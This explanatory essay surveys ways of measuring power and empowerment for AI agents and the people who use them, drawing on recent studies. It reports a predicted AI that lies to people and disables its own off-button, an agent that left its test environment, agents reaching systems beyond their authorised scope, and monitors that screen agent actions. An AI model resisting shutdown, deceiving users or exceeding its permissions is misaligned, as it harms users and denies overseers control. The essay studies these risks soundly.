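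Individual power and empowerment are both measured in bits, but they often give different results. Suppose the owner orders by pressing one of four buttons, and someone secretly rewires them so that each button sends the order to the wrong supplier. Her choice of button still determines the supplier, so she still has 2 bits of empowerment, but her chance of getting the supplier she wants is now zero. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compared the two measures in random one-step environments. The scores were correlated, but the same state ranked best on both measures only about half the time. An assistant that raises a person's empowerment may therefore not help her attain her goals.

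### Adding up power across people

The third step combines everyone's individual power into a single number:

P = −log₂ [sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × I)].

The parameter ξ determines how much priority the measure gives to people with little power. In the 2026 paper, it can be any number greater than 0, and the 2025 paper suggests 1.

Suppose ξ = 1, and one person has 1 bit of power while another has 5. The sum is 1/2 + 1/32 = 0.531, so P is 0.91. If both have 3 bits, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and P is 2. The total is 6 bits in both cases, but P is more than twice as high when the two people have equal power.

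This is a stronger preference for equality than it may seem, because bits are logarithms. Someone with 1 bit can choose among the equivalent of 2 goals they are sure to achieve, someone with 3 bits among 8, and someone with 5 bits among 32. Moving two people from 1 and 5 bits to 3 bits each gives the first person 6 more goals and takes 24 from the second.

This preference comes mainly from two axioms. The first, which Heitzig and Potham call "disempowerment focus", requires that P stay the same if we add a person with unlimited power, so adding her can't make up for other people's lack of power. The second requires that P rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as the transfer doesn't reverse which of them has more. Heitzig and Potham also show that a different axiom can replace the second. Under that axiom, no gain to one person can make up for certain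 losses to another who started with equal power.

The resulting protection is limited. Suppose ξ = 1 and everyone starts with 1 bit. If one person drops to 0, no gain by one other person can make up for it, but P rises if two others each go above 2 bits. ξ would have to be about 20 to rule out such a trade no matter how much a million other people gained. P would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful person, so a trivial gain for her could outweigh large losses for everyone else, which might be hard to accept.

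Adding a person with finite power also lowers P. For one person with 3 bits of power, P is 3, and for two such people it is 2. P is therefore unsuitable for comparing populations of different sizes. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to face problems of population ethics.

Their measure can show when power is zero-sum. Suppose two business partners each favour one of four suppliers, and neither knows which the other favours. The table compares three arrangements, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no discounting.

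| Arrangement | First partner, in bits | Second partner, in bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, and the first partner always chooses | 2 | −2 | −2.09 |
| One order, and a coin toss decides who chooses | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.36 |
| A separate order for each partner | 2 | 2 | 1 |

(The example leaves out Heitzig and Potham's rule that the present state must satisfy at least one possible goal, which would prevent negative scores.)

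When the partners share one order, the first can gain only at the second's expense, as in Mills's account. When each has a separate order, both have full control, and neither has less than under the first two arrangements. This fits Parsons's claim that people can create power, although here they do it by dividing decisions instead of making them together.

### Side effects of the objective

Heitzig and Potham analyse how an AI would behave if it tended to choose actions that increase a long-term version of P. They prove some of their conclusions for simple situations, and the others are informal predictions.

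The AI would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. Asking her to confirm once raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time would lower it, because the added delay would outweigh the gain in accuracy. The AI would also avoid offering a person so many options that she often picked the wrong one. An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to do either, because that measure doesn't include human error.

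Other effects are more worrying, and Heitzig and Potham list several:

- The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain their goals. For example, it might tell two neighbours that each has promised to help repair a shared road, so that both turn up.
- It would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose the power its help gives them. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not if people seemed too likely to pause or destroy it, or if they would lose too much power while it was paused.
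- It might gain more power than the people it was helping. If it did research on their behalf, for instance, it might be the only one able to understand some of the results.

They say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because the AI causes them only when they increase people's power as it measures it. But that measurement depends on the AI's model of people, and someone who objects to being deceived may not be reassured that the deception made her more capable. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any difference between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and its own model of that behaviour, which would discourage such lies.

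The resistance to being switched off reveals a more basic problem, which is that P counts what people can do with the AI's help as their own power and has no term for the AI's power over them. If people relied on an AI for nearly everything and couldn't switch it off, P could be very high as long as the AI kept helping them, even though they could achieve very little if it stopped. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if there were a small chance that it would later start acting at random, or even try to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it.

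## Whether an AI agent's capability is its power

Suppose the owner replaces her purchasing agent with a far more capable one and changes nothing else. Under DELEGATION, the new agent can still order only from A or B. Is it more powerful than the old one?

Anyone who judges power by an agent's permissions and position would say that capability is not power. A chess program that beats every human player can't spend a dollar unless someone connects it to a bank account. Two copies of one model have identical abilities, but only a copy with a payment card can buy things.

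Anyone who judges power by ability can answer that permissions restrain only agents that can't get around them. The new agent might work out the password to the ordering system, or persuade the owner to add C to its list. On this view, the agent's power includes whatever it is able to do, even if the owner's rules forbid it.

### Estimating empowerment from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) proposes using empowerment, the information an agent's actions carry about the later state of the world, as a proxy for its general capability. If the proposal is right, researchers could compare agents without writing tasks and marking the results.

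Standard empowerment is a maximum over everything the agent could do, while their "effective empowerment" depends on what it actually does. Under DELEGATION, the agent's standard empowerment is 1 bit. Its effective empowerment is also 1 bit if it orders from A and B equally often, but only 0.47 bits if it orders from B in one month out of ten, and zero if it always orders from A. Effective empowerment is therefore closer to a measure of using power than of having it. An agent that behaved predictably during a test would get a low estimate, whatever else it was able to do.

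Their method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from written records of an agent's behaviour:

1. It takes a moment from a record and notes what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed some random number of steps later.
2. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Two descriptions of the same situation, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", should get similar numbers.
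3. Two scoring functions learn to pick out the true later observation from others taken from different records. One uses only the earlier observation, and the other also uses the action.
4. The average difference between their scores is the estimate, because it reflects how much knowing the action helps to predict what comes later.

If an agent orders from A and B equally often, someone who doesn't know this month's action gives B a 1/2 chance of getting the order. Someone who knows the agent chose B puts that chance at 1. The action doubles the probability, which counts as 1 bit.

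Song and colleagues checked the method in two simple environments where they could also calculate empowerment directly: a small grid with boxes in it, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means the same order. In the grid, an agent walled in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment. It had more when there was a way out, and more still when it could move the boxes.

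Rewording the observations was a harder test. A direct count made large errors because it treats every wording as a new state. EELMA performed well in the grid but was less reliable in the puzzle, where its estimate in one comparison averaged 0.025 bits when the true figure was 0.295.

### What raised the estimates

Agents had more effective empowerment when they were told to reason step by step before acting. Without that instruction, their estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. Letting agents see their last three steps instead of none raised it in the puzzle from about 0.3 bits to 0.4. Stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored higher than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Adding boxes or disks made agents less successful and widened the gap between their empowerment and the theoretical maximum.

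These results favour the view that ability matters, because none of the changes to reasoning, memory or model gave an agent a new permission. They also fit Turner and colleagues' adjusted version of POWER, which counts only the policies an agent knows.

The evidence from more realistic settings is weaker. Song and colleagues tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding a printer's price range. Empowerment correlated strongly with performance on three of the sites (0.83 to 0.94). On the fourth, a shop, they found no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

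Their measure of performance also gives less credit for a task that takes more steps. A plain count of completed tasks gives a different picture:

| Model | Tasks completed, out of 655 | Empowerment on GitLab, in bits | On Reddit | On the shop | On the shop's admin site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| o3 | 99 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

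OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks, but its estimated empowerment was below GPT-4o's on every site and below GPT-4o-mini's on two sites. An owner who mainly wants to know what an agent could eventually bring about would be wrong to rank these three models by empowerment.

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment there. In 40% of its runs, it left the simulated site for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues regard the empowerment estimate as inflated, since the agent failed at its tasks. The estimate is more useful as evidence about power, because an agent's owner would want to know that it could leave the test environment.

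A different failure on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has no such use. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, all three models nearly always failed, and the smallest models had the highest empowerment because they invented invalid commands and got back many different error messages. Their actions determined what they saw next, but control over error messages is inconsequential.

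Figures from different tests are not comparable either. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) want to measure empowerment per unit of energy. They argue that comparisons are meaningful only if researchers first fix conventions, including where the system's boundary lies, how finely to distinguish its states, how far ahead to look and which costs to count. An agent with 0.7 bits of empowerment on a forum may have more or less power than one with 0.7 bits in an airline's booking system.

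### Finding a password

Song and colleagues also ran a small experiment on gaining access. They changed the shop's admin site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could see its previous step. It failed all 20 attempts without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed all 182 attempts.

Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the approximation can.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username doesn't give access by itself. Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in estimated empowerment to detect agents that gain access to restricted systems, without listing every dangerous action in advance. But a jump doesn't show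 whether the access was legitimate, and in this experiment the agent had to log in to do its job.

This result partly supports each side of the dispute. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini started from the same page with the same permissions, and only GPT-4o, the more capable model, logged in. But the password then gave GPT-4o control over more of the site without making it any more capable.

The same is true in the purchasing case. Suppose a hidden password would also let the agent order from C and D, but only a stronger agent can find it. The table gives standard empowerment over the month's order.

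| Agent | No access and no one listening | Budget for A or B | Same budget, with a hidden password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Stronger | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Extra ability adds nothing in the first two columns, because the agent can already do everything its position allows. In the third, it doubles the agent's empowerment. Extra ability therefore adds to an agent's power only when there is something within reach that only a better agent could use. An owner can rely on her list of permissions if she is sure there is no such thing, but to be sure she has to know her system very well.

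### Scoring power in games

Another way to measure power is to add up what an agent gains in a game. In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player picks an action from a list, and labels record the action's effects, including deception, theft and changes in power.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world. It counts physical energy in watts, money, effects on people's wellbeing and effects on social standing. The score adds these up over each playthrough, then averages the totals. An agent that gains 4 units in one playthrough and 2 in another has a power of 3. Like CINC, the formula adds unlike things, so the result depends on the units chosen for each.

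Mujtaba and colleagues compared several agents on ten of the games:

| Agent | Game points | Power, with random play set at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained to win points | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained to win points, with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained to win points, then steered away from harm | 15.6 | 96 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, a language model | 12.8 | 101 |

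The steering in the fourth row is the paper's own method. It changes the action probabilities of an agent that has already been trained, so the agent doesn't need retraining. At the strength shown here, steering removed all the extra power but also most of the extra points. An older method, a penalty during training, removed about 90% of the extra power and kept nearly 90% of the extra points.

These results bear on the argument over instrumental convergence. Agents trained only to win points gathered a good deal of power, as the theorems might lead one to expect, but they could give up most of it and still win nearly as many points. Designers who can recognise power-seeking in training may therefore be able to discourage it with little loss of performance, at least in games like these.

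LLaMA 2 7B was hardly better than random play at winning points, so its low power score is not a sign of restraint. Because the model dates from 2023, its score is also no guide to the agents used in 2025 and 2026. The games can't test whether an agent would exceed its permissions, since the player may choose any action on the list.

### How much people let agents do

Developers have started to publish data on the authority that people give agents in practice. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a February study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study covered people using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions.

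According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they did so especially during complex tasks. They seem to have stopped checking every step in advance and instead watched for trouble. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

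The longest stretches that agents worked without stopping (those at the 99.9th percentile) also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth, but if the models' abilities had been the main limit, one would expect sudden jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concluded that the latitude people grant models "lags behind what they can handle". Users' tasks may also have become longer, but the data at least suggest that authority can grow while ability stays the same.

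However, switching to automatic approval doesn't always transfer much real authority. If a user had been approving every action without reading it, the agent could already do whatever it proposed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user had formal authority and the agent had real authority. Measuring how much power the switch adds would require knowing how often users refused an action and what would have happened if they had approved it.

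### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of the task itself, with a person giving a broad instruction and overseeing the work. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

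The word "leads" suggests more authority than this definition gives. Someone who leads a project usually helps decide its purpose, but at AL4 a person still sets the task and can reject the result. In Fama and Jensen's terms, Claude implements most of the work and may initiate some steps, while people monitor it. The 26% therefore measures who does the work. It could rise to 80% without Claude gaining the right to decide anything important, although its real authority would probably grow if people had less time to check each task.

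Anthropic's own models also made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model might overrate another Claude model's contribution or miss work people did in unrecorded conversations. If such errors stayed the same from month to month, the trend would be more reliable than any single month's figure, but changing the model that makes the ratings could distort the trend too.

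Outside evidence also indicates that people keep the final say. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which The Indian Express summarises in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI. Human researchers still remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

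So AI can contribute a great deal to an organisation's results before anyone hands the organisation's decisions over to it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily, so readers can't fully check METR's reasoning.

### What a record of an agent's power should include

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions that in 2026 some AI agents reached computer systems outside the scope their developers had authorised. An agent's attainable set can therefore be larger than its written permissions allow, and, as the chess program shows, it can be smaller than the agent's capability alone would suggest. A sound measure would record the agent's capability, permissions and resources, and which people or systems can reverse what it does.

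| | ADVICE | DELEGATION |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well it compares suppliers and persuades the owner | How well it compares suppliers and uses the ordering system |
| Permissions | Recommend any supplier | Order from A or B without approval |
| Resources it can direct | None | $10,000 |
| Who can reverse its choice | The owner, by ignoring the advice | The owner until it places an order, then only the supplier |

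The owner should test capability and permissions together. She could put the agent in a copy of her ordering system with its real permissions, then see which suppliers it can get an order to, including by methods she hasn't allowed. If it gets an order to C, the list of permissions is an unreliable guide to its power. If it fails, the result applies only to this agent, and she would have to repeat the test with a more capable one.

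Resources need a separate entry because a test of a single agent doesn't show what many could do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. They could attempt far more in a day than one equally capable agent.

Whoever can reverse an agent's actions needs to notice them in time. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. According to Mint, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions it analysed in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which people see about 50. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the monitor misses many of their harmful attempts.

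Timing matters just as much for a small firm. Suppose the owner reviews the agent's orders once a week, and suppliers let her cancel within two days. If the agent is equally likely to place a bad order on any day, she can cancel it only two times out of seven. If she reviewed orders every day, she could cancel every bad one she recognised, even though the agent's abilities, permissions and budget would be the same.

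## Whether people lose power when they could still refuse

Under ADVICE, the owner can ignore her agent in any month she likes. If she follows 80% of its recommendations because she wants to, has she lost any power?

If power is a capacity, people can have it without using it, so an owner who could overrule her agent but rarely does may have lost no power. Relying on good advice is also often sensible. Few people check their dentist's X-rays, and most would not call themselves powerless for that reason.

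The opposing view is that freedom to refuse matters little to someone who no longer sees any reason to. If the agent has misled the owner about her suppliers, or shaped what she wants from them, her decisions are no longer really hers. On this view, we should look at outcomes, meaning what happens to her beliefs, judgments and actions.

The two views can rank two people in opposite orders. Suppose Nora can compare suppliers, but she is busy and approves an order from a firm whose treatment of its workers she would find disgraceful. Ruth has forgotten how to compare suppliers, but her agent always recommends the one she would once have chosen. Nora has more power if we measure capacity, but Ruth has more if we measure outcomes.

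### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured outcomes. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and they studied people's conversations with its assistant, Claude. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

1. she has inaccurate beliefs about reality;
2. she makes value judgments that aren't true to her own values;
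3. she acts against her values, or someone else does so on her behalf.

They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her to put economic needs above nature, which distorts her judgment. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express her position, and she might send it because she is short of time, which distorts her action.

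By values they mean lasting principles, which a transcript seldom reveals, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That control creates potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor doesn't disempower the patient.

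The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, only software read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those barely relevant to the question, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, a mild case might be a user asking "should I send this now?", and a severe one would be a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

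Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Even at these low rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

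The rates depend on how well Opus 4.5 classified the conversations. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The 96% figure is limited evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

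Small error rates also matter a lot when the cases being counted are rare. The sample contained about 1,140 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate. The count could also be too low, because in a separate test the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

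The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely by topic. It was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% in the paper and 9.5% in Anthropic's summary, followed by society and culture, then health. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, but its rate was close to zero. The rate was about 1.2% in business and finance, which would include the owner's purchasing.

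### Approval and regret

Claude seldom pushed people into these exchanges. They asked what they should do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and they usually accepted the answer. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. Someone who measures power by capacity could reply that these people haven't lost any power, because they chose to give up the decision and can still make the next one themselves.

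People's ratings seem to support this reply only in part. Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But the share was below average when the transcript contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

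The exception was people who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. They still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still believed it. We therefore can't tell from people's approval whether they are glad of good advice or have been misled.

Regret is better evidence, because a person who regrets what she did judges it bad by her own standards. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, so regret doesn't prove that they lost power to an assistant. Signs of actual distortion were also rare. Sharma and colleagues found them in about 1 conversation in 2,100 for beliefs and 1 in 5,600 for actions, and found none for value judgments. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

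The ratings matter partly because developers use people's preferences to train assistants, often through a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers in general. Training on such scores might therefore not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't solve it.

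They also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the topics with the highest rates, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but the increase was spread over several months. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer mistakes, people have less reason to give a thumbs down for code that doesn't run, and personal conversations become a larger share of those rated.

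### Outcomes without capacities

Sharma and colleagues say their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes rather than capacities. They count the woman who sent the wrong comment about the forest as disempowered, even though she could have written her own. They don't count a sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, because he can still get where he wants to go. They also don't object to deference in itself, as when children defer to their parents or adults choose to put themselves under another person's authority.

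The sailor is a good example of how someone can lose a skill without losing power, but only while his GPS works. If his receiver fails, or whoever runs the satellites cuts him off, he is worse off than a sailor who can navigate by the stars. An outcome measure would not detect this vulnerability until he lost the GPS. It would also detect no problem when a kind adviser's recommendations always match what the person would have done, however helpless she had become.

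The definition also covers much that isn't about power. Under it, anyone with a mistaken belief is disempowered to some extent, even if nobody misled her. Sharma and colleagues themselves describe what matters as "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond" when they explain that an empowered person may not get what she wants. Their study is better understood as measuring how well people think and choose when an assistant is involved, which is worth knowing but different from how much power they have.

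They also made this choice because they could analyse only single conversations. When an assistant writes a script for a breakup and the user replies "perfect", the transcript usually can't show whether she sent the script, what she would have written herself, or whether she could manage next time without help. It also can't show how small distortions build up over months.

Some transcripts contain hints about whether users could stop relying on the assistant. About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance or dependency, and some users were distressed at the thought of reaching a message limit. In one group of conversations, people described the assistant as their only emotional outlet. About half of them called this a problem but carried on, which casts some doubt on the claim that they could simply stop.

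### Scoring the assistant

Another approach is to test how the assistant behaves. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting in her environment. They scored 25 language models on six behaviours that they think support agency.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
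| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd value, such as caring more about palindromes than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
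| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers selected 500 varied messages from the best 2,000. Each model being tested replied once to each message. Another OpenAI model, o3, then graded each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault. For example, it deducted 7 points if the reply gave the full answer to a student who had asked for guidance.

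The spread between models was wide. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's averaged 17.8%, while OpenAI's ranged from 2.1% to 48.8%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values, with 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. (Developers have since replaced most of these models.)

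To check o3's grading, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against their average. An individual scored 0.32 against the average of the others, so people differ a good deal about which replies support a user's agency.

Their disagreement isn't surprising, because the benchmark sometimes penalises an assistant for doing what the user asked. In the tests of important decisions, the user asks the assistant to decide and gives a reason, such as stress. An assistant that agrees loses points, although it would gain points for accommodating the same user's liking for palindromes. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer low-scoring behaviour. Someone who knows her question is ambiguous might want the assistant's best guess rather than a clarifying question.

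Although agency is defined as a capacity, the tests involve no real users, so their scores can't show whether anyone's capacity rose or fell. To find out, researchers have to take the assistant away and see what people can do without it.

### Unaided skill after working with AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone did three more alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more of them than the others did.

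But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants who had the AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided test at the start instead. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to 71% solved by those who had used the AI against 77% by those who hadn't, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though people chose how to use the AI.

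Relying on the AI was reasonable in this setting. It had every solution, participants' pay didn't depend on being right, and they had no warning that they would lose access to it. Someone who copied answers for 10 minutes and then didn't bother with three hard fraction problems may have lost practice or interest, but not necessarily ability.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates a reason to learn by telling them that tests would follow and that their performance would affect their pay. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some of them, chosen at random, could use AI.

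Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards than those without, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead. Students who had used AI to explain things kept an advantage, but the few who had used it mainly to write the essay did not. Students with access also predicted AI's effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those without access overestimated it. This favours the view that relying on AI can be an informed choice, at least for people who have tried it. The fraction experiments may have had different results because of the incentives, but learning facts also differs from practising a procedure.

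Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the cost of requesting AI help with logic puzzles, and participants asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker to begin with, but a statistical model that accounted for initial ability also linked more independent effort to larger gains in skill. Predictions based on people's results with AI overestimated what they could do alone. An owner who judged her own skill by how well purchasing went with an agent could overestimate it in the same way, and her choice to rely on the agent would then be less informed than she thought.

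In Shen and Tamkin's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), professional software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who didn't. They also didn't finish significantly faster, so their choice is harder to explain as a sensible trade of learning for time.

In other studies, the effect depended on the tool's design and on who used it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help reduced high-school students' later unaided performance in mathematics, while a version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that Kestin and colleagues found substantial gains from a purpose-built physics tutor. It also reports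 that in a trial by Fan and colleagues with 117 university students, ChatGPT improved essays but made no significant difference to what students learned. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

### Doctors who stop using AI

Most of these experiments test whether AI stops people from learning a skill. The owner already knew how to choose a supplier, so evidence about experienced professionals is more relevant to her case. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can point out possible growths on the screen.

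*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

The comparison wasn't randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections critics soon raised: the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly.

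A Norwegian trial followed doctors before, during and after they used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
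| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and once the analysis adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the group's results after AI were almost the same as before it. For the experienced doctors, the data were compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp after AI. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a wide margin of error, so both studies are compatible with a smaller loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors' results also didn't improve while they had AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

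In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

The argument that reliance is a reasonable choice is weaker in medicine. A doctor may sensibly rely on a system that works well, but if it is switched off one day and she misses a growth, the person harmed is the patient, who had no part in her choice.

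### Telling delegation from lost power

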